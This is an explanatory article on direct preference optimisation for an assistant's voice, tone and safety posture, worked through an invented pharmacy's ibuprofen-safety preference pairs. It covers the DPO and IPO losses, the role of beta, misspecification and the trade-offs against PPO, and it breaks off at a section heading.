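# Direct preference optimisation for voice, tone and safety posture

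## What a preference triple is and why tone is hard to score

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method of fine-tuning a language model, which means training a finished model a little further to change its behaviour. It uses preference triples, which many practitioners call preference pairs. Each triple is a prompt with two responses, one labelled *chosen* and the other *rejected*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older and more laborious way of training a model on people's preferences. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), lists brand voice and compliance with safety standards among DPO's uses.

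### From predicting text to RLHF

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) calls a distribution over the vocabulary. To produce a reply, the software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A three-token reply with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.18, and a reply of a hundred tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of about one in 38,000.

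A model can be pictured as a distribution over all the replies it might give to a prompt, in which any particular long reply is improbable. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a *policy*, and the term is now also used for the model being trained. Training changes an assistant's manner by moving probability from one sort of reply to another, without writing a rule about politeness into the model.

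A model first learns language by pre-training on a large amount of general text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect prompts with good example responses and train the model to imitate them by raising the probability of each token in the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Somebody has to write these examples, though, and Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

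RLHF uses those relative judgements. It begins with SFT. The developers then have the SFT model write two answers to each of many prompts and ask people which they prefer. Each choice is a preference label. The developers use these labels to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. The reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer on top, and training adjusts it until the preferred answers tend to get higher numbers.

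In the last stage, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the SFT model keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate, and prevents it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

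The procedure requires several models and constant sampling from one of them during training. DPO trains the policy directly on the same labelled pairs, with a loss much like an ordinary classifier's.

### Voice, tone and safety posture

Style guides for human writers separated voice from tone before anyone needed the distinction for chatbots. Mailchimp, an email marketing company, writes in its style guide, *Voice and Tone*, that "you have the same voice all the time, but your tone changes." Adobe's *Voice and tone* makes the same distinction, defining voice as a product's personality and tone as the various ways of expressing it to different people in different situations.

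An assistant's voice is the manner that stays constant across conversations. One pharmacy's assistant writes "take it with food" where another's writes "administration with a meal is advisable", and each keeps that style whether the subject is an antacid or a refund. Tone is how the manner adapts to the situation. The plain-spoken assistant can be cheerful with a customer whose parcel came early, but it should drop the cheer for a customer whose child has just swallowed some tablets, while still being recognisably the same assistant.

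Safety posture is the model's pattern of refusing, helping fully or helping in part, and the manner in which it does so. When a customer asks for the largest daily dose of a painkiller, one assistant could give the figure on the packet and another could decline and offer a telephone number, both in the same voice. OpenAI's account of its revised Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, covers the default conversational style (warm, empathetic, open to adaptation) in a different part from the reasons for refusing. OpenAI (2025) wants the model to follow the instructions of users and developers except in specific categories that require refusal or a "safe completion", roughly an answer that helps as far as it safely can. Style and refusal are harder to separate in a conversation, where the customer will notice whether a refusal is curt or kind even though both apply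 the same rule about what to refuse.

### The pharmacy's question

An invented online pharmacy can put these terms to work. A customer asks its assistant whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets. The pharmacy wants a plain, warm voice. It also wants the assistant to give general safety information and to leave the individual decision to a pharmacist. As a data record, its first triple looks like this:

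```json
{
  "prompt": "Is it safe to take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?",
  "chosen": "Good that you checked first. Painkillers like ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and they can make some blood pressure tablets work less well. Before you take any, please speak to our pharmacist and give them the name of your tablet, because the answer depends on which one you take.",
  "rejected": "I am an AI assistant and cannot provide medical advice. Please consult a qualified healthcare professional."
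}
```

The rejected reply gives a disclaimer instead of an answer. It contains no error, but the customer learns nothing from it and may well take the ibuprofen anyway. A second triple has the same prompt and chosen reply, but its rejected reply is breezy: "No worries, you're all set! Ibuprofen is totally fine with blood pressure tablets. Feel better soon!"

The field names come from Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the documentation for TRL, a software library that trains language models. OpenAI calls the same parts *input*, *preferred_output* and *non_preferred_output*. In PyTorch's *Preference datasets*, the chosen and rejected columns each hold a full conversation with the same prompt, which may include the operator's standing instructions and several earlier turns. A short script can convert one convention into another, and all of them require both replies to answer the same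 prompt.

Hugging Face's DPO trainer and reward-model trainer take the same kind of record, so a pharmacy that switches between the two methods can keep its triples. OpenAI also offers DPO, but it is winding down its fine-tuning platform. It has closed the platform to new users, and eligible existing customers can create training jobs only until 6 January 2027.

Training would make a false statement in the chosen reply more probable, so the medical claim needs an official source. PD-Rx Pharmaceuticals' *IBUPROFEN Tablets, USP* (2025) is an American prescribing label for the 600 mg tablet. According to the label, non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), the group that includes ibuprofen, can cause high blood pressure or worsen it. Thiazide and loop diuretics, two kinds of water tablet, may also work less well in patients who take NSAIDs. The label's paragraph on heart failure and fluid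 retention adds that ibuprofen may blunt the effect of ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers, which doctors also prescribe for blood pressure. Because the evidence concerns particular classes of medicine, the chosen reply includes the word "some" and a request for the tablet's name. Perindopril is one such tablet, and the NHS's *Taking perindopril with other medicines and herbal supplements* lists ibuprofen among the medicines that may affect how it works.

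Official advice for the customer varies in strictness. The FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label*, for over-the-counter 200 mg tablets, tells people with high blood pressure to ask a doctor before use, and people on any other drug to ask a doctor or pharmacist. The NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* tells patients on blood pressure medicines to talk to their doctor first. New Zealand's Healthify is stricter. Its *NSAIDs and blood pressure medicines* tells people on these medicines to avoid anti-inflammatories, and to check with a pharmacist or other provider if they want to take one. The chosen reply follows the "ask first" advice. A pharmacy could reasonably prefer the stricter advice, or want the doctor mentioned, and its pharmacists should decide that before anyone writes a triple, because DPO can train a model to give either version equally easily.

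### Why a single number is hard to write

If the pharmacy graded replies instead of comparing them, someone would have to write down what earns points. The first difficulty is that many different replies would be good. A reply that opened by asking for the tablet's name would be as good as the chosen one above, and so would one that began with the pharmacist's opening hours and gave the warning afterwards. Unlike an answer key for arithmetic, the marking scheme would have to give equal marks to texts that share few words. OpenAI recommends DPO for such cases, where quality is subjective and several outputs are valid.

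Quality also depends on who is speaking and to whom. In one set of examples in the same guide, the chosen replies are clear and professional, and the rejected ones are slangy ("Yo, just leave some quick stars or whatever"). In a later example, for a fictional company named Good Vibes Corp, the chosen reply is full of emojis and capital letters, and the rejected reply is a single businesslike sentence. Adding more of a good feature can also make a reply worse, even within a single voice. Mailchimp likes humour but warns its writers that forced humour can be worse than none.

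OpenAI wrote a scale to measure the Good Vibes tone. A language model, called the judge, scores each reply from 0 to 4. A reply that is polite and positive but not obviously enthusiastic gets a 2. A 3 requires a warm second-person tone and at least one emoji, exclamation mark or upbeat phrase. A 4 requires several such cues, along with clear empathy and proactive help. The untuned model averaged 2.525, which may look more precise than it is because the scale relies partly on counting cues such as exclamation marks.

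This may do no harm at a gadget shop. At the pharmacy, a judge that strictly followed the rubric's wording would give the breezy reply a 3 and the careful one a 2. (A judge with some medical knowledge might call the breezy reply unhelpful and give it 0, but that score would come mostly from the judge's knowledge, not the rubric.) The pharmacy could repair the rubric by adding points for accuracy and deducting points for cheerfulness about risk. It would then have to decide how many points for warmth a missing warning should cancel, and whether it should cancel as many when the question is about sun cream.

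A labeller comparing two replies doesn't have to score either one. She only has to decide which one the pharmacy should have sent. This is plausibly easier than grading, since a grader must apply the same standard to hundreds of replies and agree with colleagues about what a 3 looks like. The published remark by Rafailov and colleagues contrasts comparison with writing demonstrations, not with grading. The advantage over grading shrinks when the two replies are nearly equal, or when one is kinder and the other more accurate, because the labeller then faces the rubric author's trade-off with each pair.

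### The score inside a comparison

Comparisons still imply a score. The pharmacy prefers the chosen reply to the disclaimer, and it would presumably prefer the disclaimer to the breezy reply, which could hurt somebody. So it should prefer the chosen reply to the breezy one, and OpenAI asks for this sort of consistency in preference data. Once the three replies are in a consistent order, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 can express that order.

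Both RLHF and DPO assume more than that people can rank responses. As Rafailov and colleagues describe it, people's preferences are generated by a hidden reward, or score. The two are usually related by the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, either response is equally likely to be preferred, but when the gap is wide, nearly everyone prefers the response with the higher reward. With DPO, the pharmacy doesn't have to write this score by hand, but the method still assumes that the score exists.

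Real preferences can break the assumption that each reply has a single score. A labeller may prefer a warm reply to a brief one, the brief one to a bulleted one, and the bulleted one to the warm one, and no three scores can reproduce that ordering. Or half the staff may like exclamation marks and half detest them, in which case the best-fitting scores for replies with and without them are equal, even though nobody on the staff is indifferent.

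The implied score also carries less information than a grade. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best policy under RLHF's objective. Triples therefore don't show whether the ibuprofen answer is better than an answer about a late parcel. The pharmacy doesn't need that comparison, since its assistant never has to choose between the two.

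### What the rejected reply adds

Without the *rejected* field, the record is an ordinary SFT example, as Hugging Face points out in its instructions for converting datasets. The pharmacy could train on the chosen reply alone. The model would become more likely to produce that reply and, with enough similar examples, others that share its short sentences, warning and referral to the pharmacist. This is a respectable method for tone, and OpenAI lists tone among the things that both SFT and DPO are good for.

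SFT provides no information about the alternatives to the chosen reply. In an invented example, an untrained assistant gives 10% of its probability to replies like the chosen one, 60% to disclaimers and 30% to breezy reassurance. SFT raises the good replies to 40%. If the other two kinds shrink in proportion, disclaimers fall to 40% and breezy replies to 20%, so the assistant refuses as often as it helps. A real model may not follow these proportions, since disclaimers and the chosen reply both direct the customer to a professional, and training on the chosen reply may also affect the probability of disclaimers.

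DPO trains a model to make the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one. It works well after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and OpenAI recommends running SFT on some of the preferred responses first.

What a model learns from a triple depends on how the two replies differ. The chosen reply and the disclaimer both send the customer to a professional, but only the chosen reply contains the facts, so that pair favours helping over refusing. The chosen reply and the breezy one are about equally friendly, but only the chosen reply includes the warning and the referral. A model trained only against disclaimers could drift towards saying yes to everybody, and one trained only against breezy reassurance could drift towards over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. The chosen reply is also much longer than either rejected one, and the model can learn to prefer longer replies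 just as readily, although the pharmacy never meant to teach that.

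## How the loss turns a pair into a change in the model

For each triple, DPO uses four probabilities, those of the chosen and rejected replies under both the policy and the reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO training, usually the SFT model. A formula combines the four probabilities into a loss, a single number that is large when the policy fits the label badly. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to lower the loss. Rafailov and colleagues derived the formula from the RLHF objective, and most objections to DPO concern a step in that derivation.

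### The probability of a preference

Let $x$ stand for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen ("winning") response, $y_l$ for the rejected ("losing") one, and $r(x,y)$ for the hidden reward of a response $y$. The Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that a person prefers $y_w$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The sign $\succ$ means "beats". The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a reward gap of 1.1 gives 75%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

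Developers train RLHF's reward model by looking for parameters that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of $-\log P$ (all logarithms here are natural). The loss for one triple is therefore $-\log \sigma$ of the gap between the two rewards. DPO uses the same loss but replaces the reward with a different expression.

### The best policy for a given reward

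In its second stage, RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the penalty for moving away from the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and beta ($\beta$) sets its strength. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average *log-ratio*, $\log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)]$, over the policy's responses. The log-ratio is 0 if a response is equally likely under both models, and 2 if it is about 7.4 times as likely under the policy.

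PPO improves the policy on this objective by sampling and adjusting, but the best policy also has an exact formula. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so the objective is the average of $r - \beta \times$ log-ratio. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the task into minimising the average of the log-ratio minus $r/\beta$. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, this is the average of $\log[\pi / (\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta})]$. The denominator doesn't sum to one over all responses, so dividing it by its total, $Z(x)$, makes it a proper distribution:

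$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The remaining expression is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ minus $\log Z(x)$, and $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

The formula starts from the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by an exponential of the reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Take the pharmacy's untrained assistant again, and treat each of its three kinds of reply as a single reply. With rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the best policies are:

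| | Good reply | Disclaimer | Breezy reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Best policy, beta 1 | 28% | 61% | 11% |
| Best policy, beta 0.5 | 54% | 43% | 3% |
| Best policy, beta 0.1 | 99.97% | 0.03% | almost 0 |

Adding up three replies is easy, but for a real model, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible responses of exactly twenty tokens. Nobody could compute the best policy this way, even with a perfect reward model.

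### The reward as a log-ratio

Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by solving the same equation for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward of a response is thus $\beta$ times its log-ratio under the best policy, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both replies in a triple answer the same prompt, so this term cancels. It would not cancel if the chosen reply answered a prompt about ibuprofen and the rejected reply answered one about a late parcel, because the two prompts would have different values of $Z$.

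The last step puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown best policy. The letter $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable parameters, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of triples. If $\rho(y)$ is a response's log-ratio under this policy, $\log[\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)]$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w) - \beta\,\rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

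The expression inside $\sigma$ is the *margin*. The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with beta times the log-ratio as the reward, so a policy trained by DPO also serves as a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, any reward function can be written in this form for some policy, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. The proof does not guarantee that a particular neural network can produce that policy.

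### The pharmacy's triple in numbers

The pharmacy's first triple sets the careful ibuprofen reply against the disclaimer. In this example, beta is 0.1 and the log-probabilities are invented. The reference model gives the chosen reply a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −38. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. Every DPO run starts at this value, whatever its data. The table adds two states the policy might reach later.

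| | Log-probabilities (chosen, rejected) | Log-ratios (chosen, rejected) | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −42, −38 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen reply rises | −40, −48 | +2, −10 | 1.2 | 0.263 |
| Both replies fall | −45, −53 | −3, −15 | 1.2 | 0.263 |

In the second row, the chosen reply is about seven times more likely than at the start and the rejected reply is far less likely, which is what the pharmacy wanted. The third row has the same loss, even though the chosen reply is now about 20 times less likely than at the start. This is because the loss depends only on the margin, the difference between the two log-ratios, which is 12 in both rows.

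When the chosen and rejected replies both lose probability, it goes to replies outside the triple. These may be good paraphrases of the chosen reply or something worse, and the loss does not distinguish between them. In *Suan*, a paper on preference training for safety, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) note that most methods of this family have losses that depend on the policy only through the difference between the two log-probabilities. These methods are all open to likelihood displacement, in which the probability of chosen replies falls while the margin grows. Researchers have measured this effect in real runs.

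A fall in the chosen reply's probability isn't always a fault. In the earlier table, the pharmacy prefers disclaimers to breezy replies, yet at a beta of 0.5 the best policy lowers disclaimers from 60% to 43%, because a better reply replaces some of them. In that case, if a triple has the disclaimer as its chosen reply, the probability of that reply should fall.

The reference model's ranking of the two replies also matters. At the start, the rejected reply is $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely as the chosen one. If training moved the log-probabilities to −41.5 for the chosen reply and −38.5 for the rejected one, the margin would be 0.1. Because that is positive, the triple would count as correctly ordered in a training log, but the rejected reply would still be about 20 times as likely as the chosen one. To make the two equally likely, the margin must reach 0.4, a loss of 0.513. If the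 reference gap were 40 instead of 4, as it could be when the chosen reply is much longer, the loss would have to fall to about 0.018.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often open models trained with DPO or RLHF gave the preferred response in a dataset a higher probability than the other one. On most of the common datasets the figure was below 60%, and DPO rarely corrected an ordering that the reference model had wrong. Longer responses have lower probabilities, which lowers the figure, but dividing by length only brought the tested models to 53% or 54% on one dataset. The researchers don't recommend the measure as a test of quality. A model can give good answers without ranking two prepared texts correctly.

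### The gradient

The gradient is the list of slopes that tells the training software how the loss changes with each parameter. For the DPO loss it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the first term in the inner brackets raises the log-probability of the chosen reply. The second term, which SFT lacks, lowers the log-probability of the rejected reply.

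The factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5 for every triple. In the ibuprofen example, it drops to 0.23 once the margin reaches 1.2, and it would be below 0.01 at a margin of 5. If the policy had moved in the wrong direction, to a margin of −1.2, the weight would be 0.77. Training therefore concentrates on the triples that the policy still orders wrongly or only barely orders correctly.

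Rafailov and colleagues tested a simpler method without this weight, called unlikelihood training, which raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's at a constant strength. When summarising Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the method keeps lowering it at full strength and eventually damages the model's ordinary language too.

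The weight depends only on the margin, so, as Cherednichenko and Klypa point out, a pair of very improbable replies gets the same weight as a pair with the same margin that the model often writes. A pharmacy could therefore spend much of its training teaching the model to avoid replies it would hardly ever have written.

### What beta does to a mild taste

Beta is easiest to understand where people disagree. Suppose 75% of labellers prefer a reply that opens with a friendly remark, and 25% prefer the same reply without it. Chen, Malladi and colleagues derive the policy that would result from perfect training on the true proportions, by either DPO or RLHF:

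$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of labellers who prefer $y_w$. If $\alpha$ is 0.75, then $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ is 3, so the best policy multiplies the odds of the friendly reply by $3^{1/\beta}$. The table gives the multiplier for a few values of $\alpha$.

| Share preferring the reply | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.5 |
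|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 58 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 59,049 | 9 |
| 90% | about 3.5 billion | 81 |

At a beta of 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments, a mild preference becomes a near-certainty. A quarter of the staff disliked the friendly opening, but a perfectly trained assistant would hardly ever leave it out, unless the reference model gave it a very low probability. At 0.5, the reference model has more influence. If it favoured the plain reply by 55 to 1, training would multiply the friendly reply's odds by 9, and the plain reply would still be about six times as likely.

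The margin that fits the labels is the logarithm of 3, about 1.10, whether beta is 0.1 or 0.5, since $\sigma(1.10)$ is 0.75. To produce that margin, the two log-ratios must differ by 11 when beta is 0.1, but by only 2.2 when beta is 0.5. Beta therefore sets how far the policy must move to match a given strength of preference, not how strong the preference is, so margins from runs with different betas are not directly comparable.

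Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) observe in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that when labellers split 50–50, the best policy keeps the reference model's ratio between the probabilities of the two replies. In their translation and summarisation experiments, adding near-tied pairs to the DPO data kept the policy closer to the reference model but made the results worse. If a pharmacy included pairs of equally good greetings in its data, they would limit how much the model changed.

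These multipliers describe the end point of perfect training, and real runs stop well short of it. Beta is also not a dependable control during training. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained a Llama 3.1 model with DPO at several values of beta and found that the setting did not predictably limit the model's drift from its reference.

### Which words get the credit

A label covers the whole reply. Because a reply's probability is a product over its tokens, its log-probability is a sum:

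$$\log \pi_\theta(y|x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the response. The gradient weights every token equally, pushing the probability of the chosen reply's tokens up and that of the rejected reply's tokens down.

In the ibuprofen example, the chosen reply's log-probability rose from −42 to −40. The loss is the same whether one token accounts for the whole rise, by going from a probability of 0.1 to 0.74, or each of the reply's roughly sixty tokens becomes about 3% likelier. The rejected reply's fall from −38 to −48 could come almost entirely from its first word, if the model learned not to open with "I". That model would stop writing this disclaimer but might still write one that opens with "Unfortunately".

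The pharmacist who labelled the pair preferred the chosen reply because it contains the facts about blood pressure, but the triple doesn't record her reason. The chosen reply also opens by praising the customer, uses short words, mentions "our pharmacist", asks for the tablet's name and is longer. The rejected reply calls itself an AI assistant. DPO can't separate these traits using a single triple, so it strengthens or weakens them all together. Over several hundred triples, small changes in the same direction add up for a trait that appears in nearly every chosen reply, while the effects of incidental wording tend to cancel out. The model will also learn any unintended trait that accompanies the intended one in every triple.

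DPO gets little training signal from what the two replies share. If both began with the same sentence, its tokens would have the same probabilities in both sums, and their contributions to the margin and the gradient would cancel exactly. After the first difference, the cancellation is only approximate, because the same word now follows different text. Both ibuprofen replies use "please" and send the customer to a professional. DPO makes "please" more likely after "Before you take any" and less likely after "cannot provide medical advice". Overall, the pair probably does little to make the model more polite or more inclined to refer people to a pharmacist.

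RLHF's reward model also gives one number to a whole reply, but PPO trains a further network, called a critic, that DPO does not have. The critic estimates how much reward to expect from a partly written reply, and PPO uses these estimates to credit some tokens more than others. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists the critic as part of PPO's extra overhead.

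### Unanimous labels and the IPO loss

When everybody prefers the same reply, $\alpha$ is 1, so the fraction $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ in the formula for a mild taste is infinite, and so is the best policy's ratio between the two replies. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) made this their main objection to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only an infinite gap in reward can produce a preference of 100%. The best policy then gives the losing reply a probability of zero, whatever the value of beta, so the penalty that should keep the policy near the reference model has no effect.

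Preference data normally looks unanimous, though real unanimity may be rare. If four pharmacists compare two replies and split three to one, the pharmacy could write four triples, one of them reversed, and the average loss would be lowest at a margin of 1.10. More often it will write a single triple for the majority view. The loss on that triple has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a true preference of 80% looks like 100% because only a few people labelled the pair.

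RLHF has the same defect in theory, since its reward model should also learn infinite rewards from unanimous labels. In practice, the authors argue, developers regularise the reward model, restraining its training so that the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can take effect. DPO has no reward model, so it loses this accidental protection. Developers can stop a DPO run early, and the shrinking weight in the gradient slows the growth of the margin, but the loss itself still sets no limit on the margin.

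Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses the same triples with a different loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is the chosen reply's log-ratio minus the rejected reply's, and $\tau$ plays the role of beta. IPO sets a target for this gap rather than rewarding ever larger ones. With $\tau$ at 0.1 the target is 5, so the chosen reply's odds against the rejected one should rise by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, and then stop. The ibuprofen triple's gap of 12 is above the target, so IPO would reduce it. If the data contained the full three-to-one split, the best gap for that pair alone would be 2.5, and the odds would rise by a factor of about 12, compared with 59,049 under DPO.

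The supporting experiments are very small. In one, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used no language model, only policies trained over three abstract options with one label for each pair. DPO ended with nearly all the probability on the winner at every strength of regularisation, while IPO stayed near the reference when regularisation was strong. Cherednichenko and Klypa later compared the methods on a range of open-weight models and found that IPO was good at avoiding over-refusal but made the models only marginally safer. They used IPO's published default settings, and a different target might have done better. A cap on the gap is more attractive when training a friendly greeting than when training a model to avoid a reply that could poison somebody.

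IPO doesn't fix DPO's other weakness. Its loss also depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so it is the same for the two later states of the ibuprofen triple, even though the chosen reply becomes more likely in one and less likely in the other.

### When the model cannot represent the best policy

The derivation allowed the policy to be any distribution over responses. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible pairs of prompt and response, and changing a parameter to suit one reply changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this limit can make DPO *misspecified*, which means that the truth is not among the answers the method can give. DPO can only give rewards that correspond to some setting of the model's parameters. If the true reward is not among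 them, DPO gives the nearest available one, and which reward counts as nearest depends on how many comparisons of each pair of replies the dataset contains.

Their main example has three responses, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. These responses can stand for the pharmacy's disclaimer, good reply and breezy reply. The model has only one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the three responses probabilities in the proportions $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At the start $\theta$ is 0, so each response has a probability of one third. Raising $\theta$ makes the disclaimer more likely and the good reply less likely, and no value of $\theta$ can make both more likely than the breezy reply.

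Suppose nearly all the triples compare the disclaimer with the breezy reply. The disclaimer is correctly labelled as the better reply, and the model can fit those labels only by raising $\theta$. With an illustrative beta of 2, $\theta$ settles near 0.5. Disclaimers then get 51% of the probability, breezy replies 31% and good replies 19%. The average reward falls from 2 to 1.88, even though every label is correct and the data is unlimited. If the preferences were the same but nearly all the triples compared the good reply with the disclaimer, $\theta$ would move to about −0.25, good replies would rise to 42%, and the average reward would rise to 2.09.

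RLHF would not make this mistake if its reward model were accurate. It scores the policy's own responses and moves the parameter in whichever direction raises the average score. Gopalan and colleagues therefore conclude that its policy stage cannot end with a lower true reward than it started with, even for a limited model. This guarantee requires an accurate reward model, which is a separate network that has to learn from the same triples.

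It is less clear how much of this applies to a model with billions of parameters. The general analysis assumes a large beta, which keeps the policy close to the reference, but practitioners commonly use a small one. A large model can probably fit a few hundred triples almost perfectly, and the danger then is that the margin grows without limit, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe. The constraint would show up on prompts outside the dataset, where the model has to reuse parameters that training adjusted for something else.

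Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds an extra adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. A penalty restricts these numbers to the part of the reward that the model's parameters cannot express, so that trying to fit that part no longer distorts the parameters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The improvement is large, but MMLU-Pro tests knowledge rather than tone or safety, and the result doesn't prove that misspecification caused DPO's small gain. The three-response example is more useful for the pharmacy, which could easily collect hundreds of triples in which a cautious disclaimer beats a dangerous reply, and too few in which a helpful answer beats the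 disclaimer.

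## Choosing between preference pairs and a reward model

The pharmacy can use its triples for DPO, or to train a reward model for PPO. DPO is cheaper, and it would lead to the same assistant if the assumptions behind its loss held exactly. They hold only roughly, though, and a reward model has other uses.

### What each route needs

DPO keeps two models in memory, the policy and the reference model. PPO typically keeps four, because it also needs the reward model and the critic. In a common set-up, a model in training takes up about 16 bytes per parameter, for its weights, gradients and optimiser state, while a frozen model takes up 2. DPO trains the policy and freezes the reference model, which comes to about 144 GB if each has 8 billion parameters. PPO trains the policy and the critic and freezes the other two, which comes to about 288 GB if all four are that size. Neither figure includes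 the working memory needed to process the text.

DPO's triples don't change during training, so the software can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once at the start and then unload that model. PPO needs the reference model throughout training because its policy keeps generating new replies. Developers can reduce PPO's computing requirements by dropping the critic, and Liu and colleagues list several reinforcement learning methods that do this, including GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO samples several replies to a prompt and compares each reply's reward with the group's average instead of a critic's estimate.

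Sampling is also slow, because a model has to write a reply one token at a time, whereas it can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a finished reply in a single pass. PPO has to sample every reply it learns from, while DPO uses replies that already exist. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which compares the two methods across many datasets, describes DPO as more efficient in compute, speed and engineering effort.

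The extra work of training a reward model gives the pharmacy a scorer it can keep. A pharmacist can type in a reply that nobody has labelled, such as "Take a double dose, you'll be fine!", and see its score before the assistant is trained. If the score is too high, she can add comparisons and retrain only the reward model. The score comes without reasons, but she can look for them by shortening the reply or removing the exclamation mark and scoring it again. The same scorer can label new triples or train next year's assistant. It can also pick the best of several replies before the customer sees one, although Rafailov and colleagues consider this impractical even for a moderate number of replies, because the assistant must write every candidate for every question.

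DPO also produces a score, beta times the log-ratio, but the network that provides the score is the assistant itself. If training has raised the score of breezy replies, it has already made the assistant breezier, and the pharmacy must retrain the assistant to correct this.

### Head-to-head experiments

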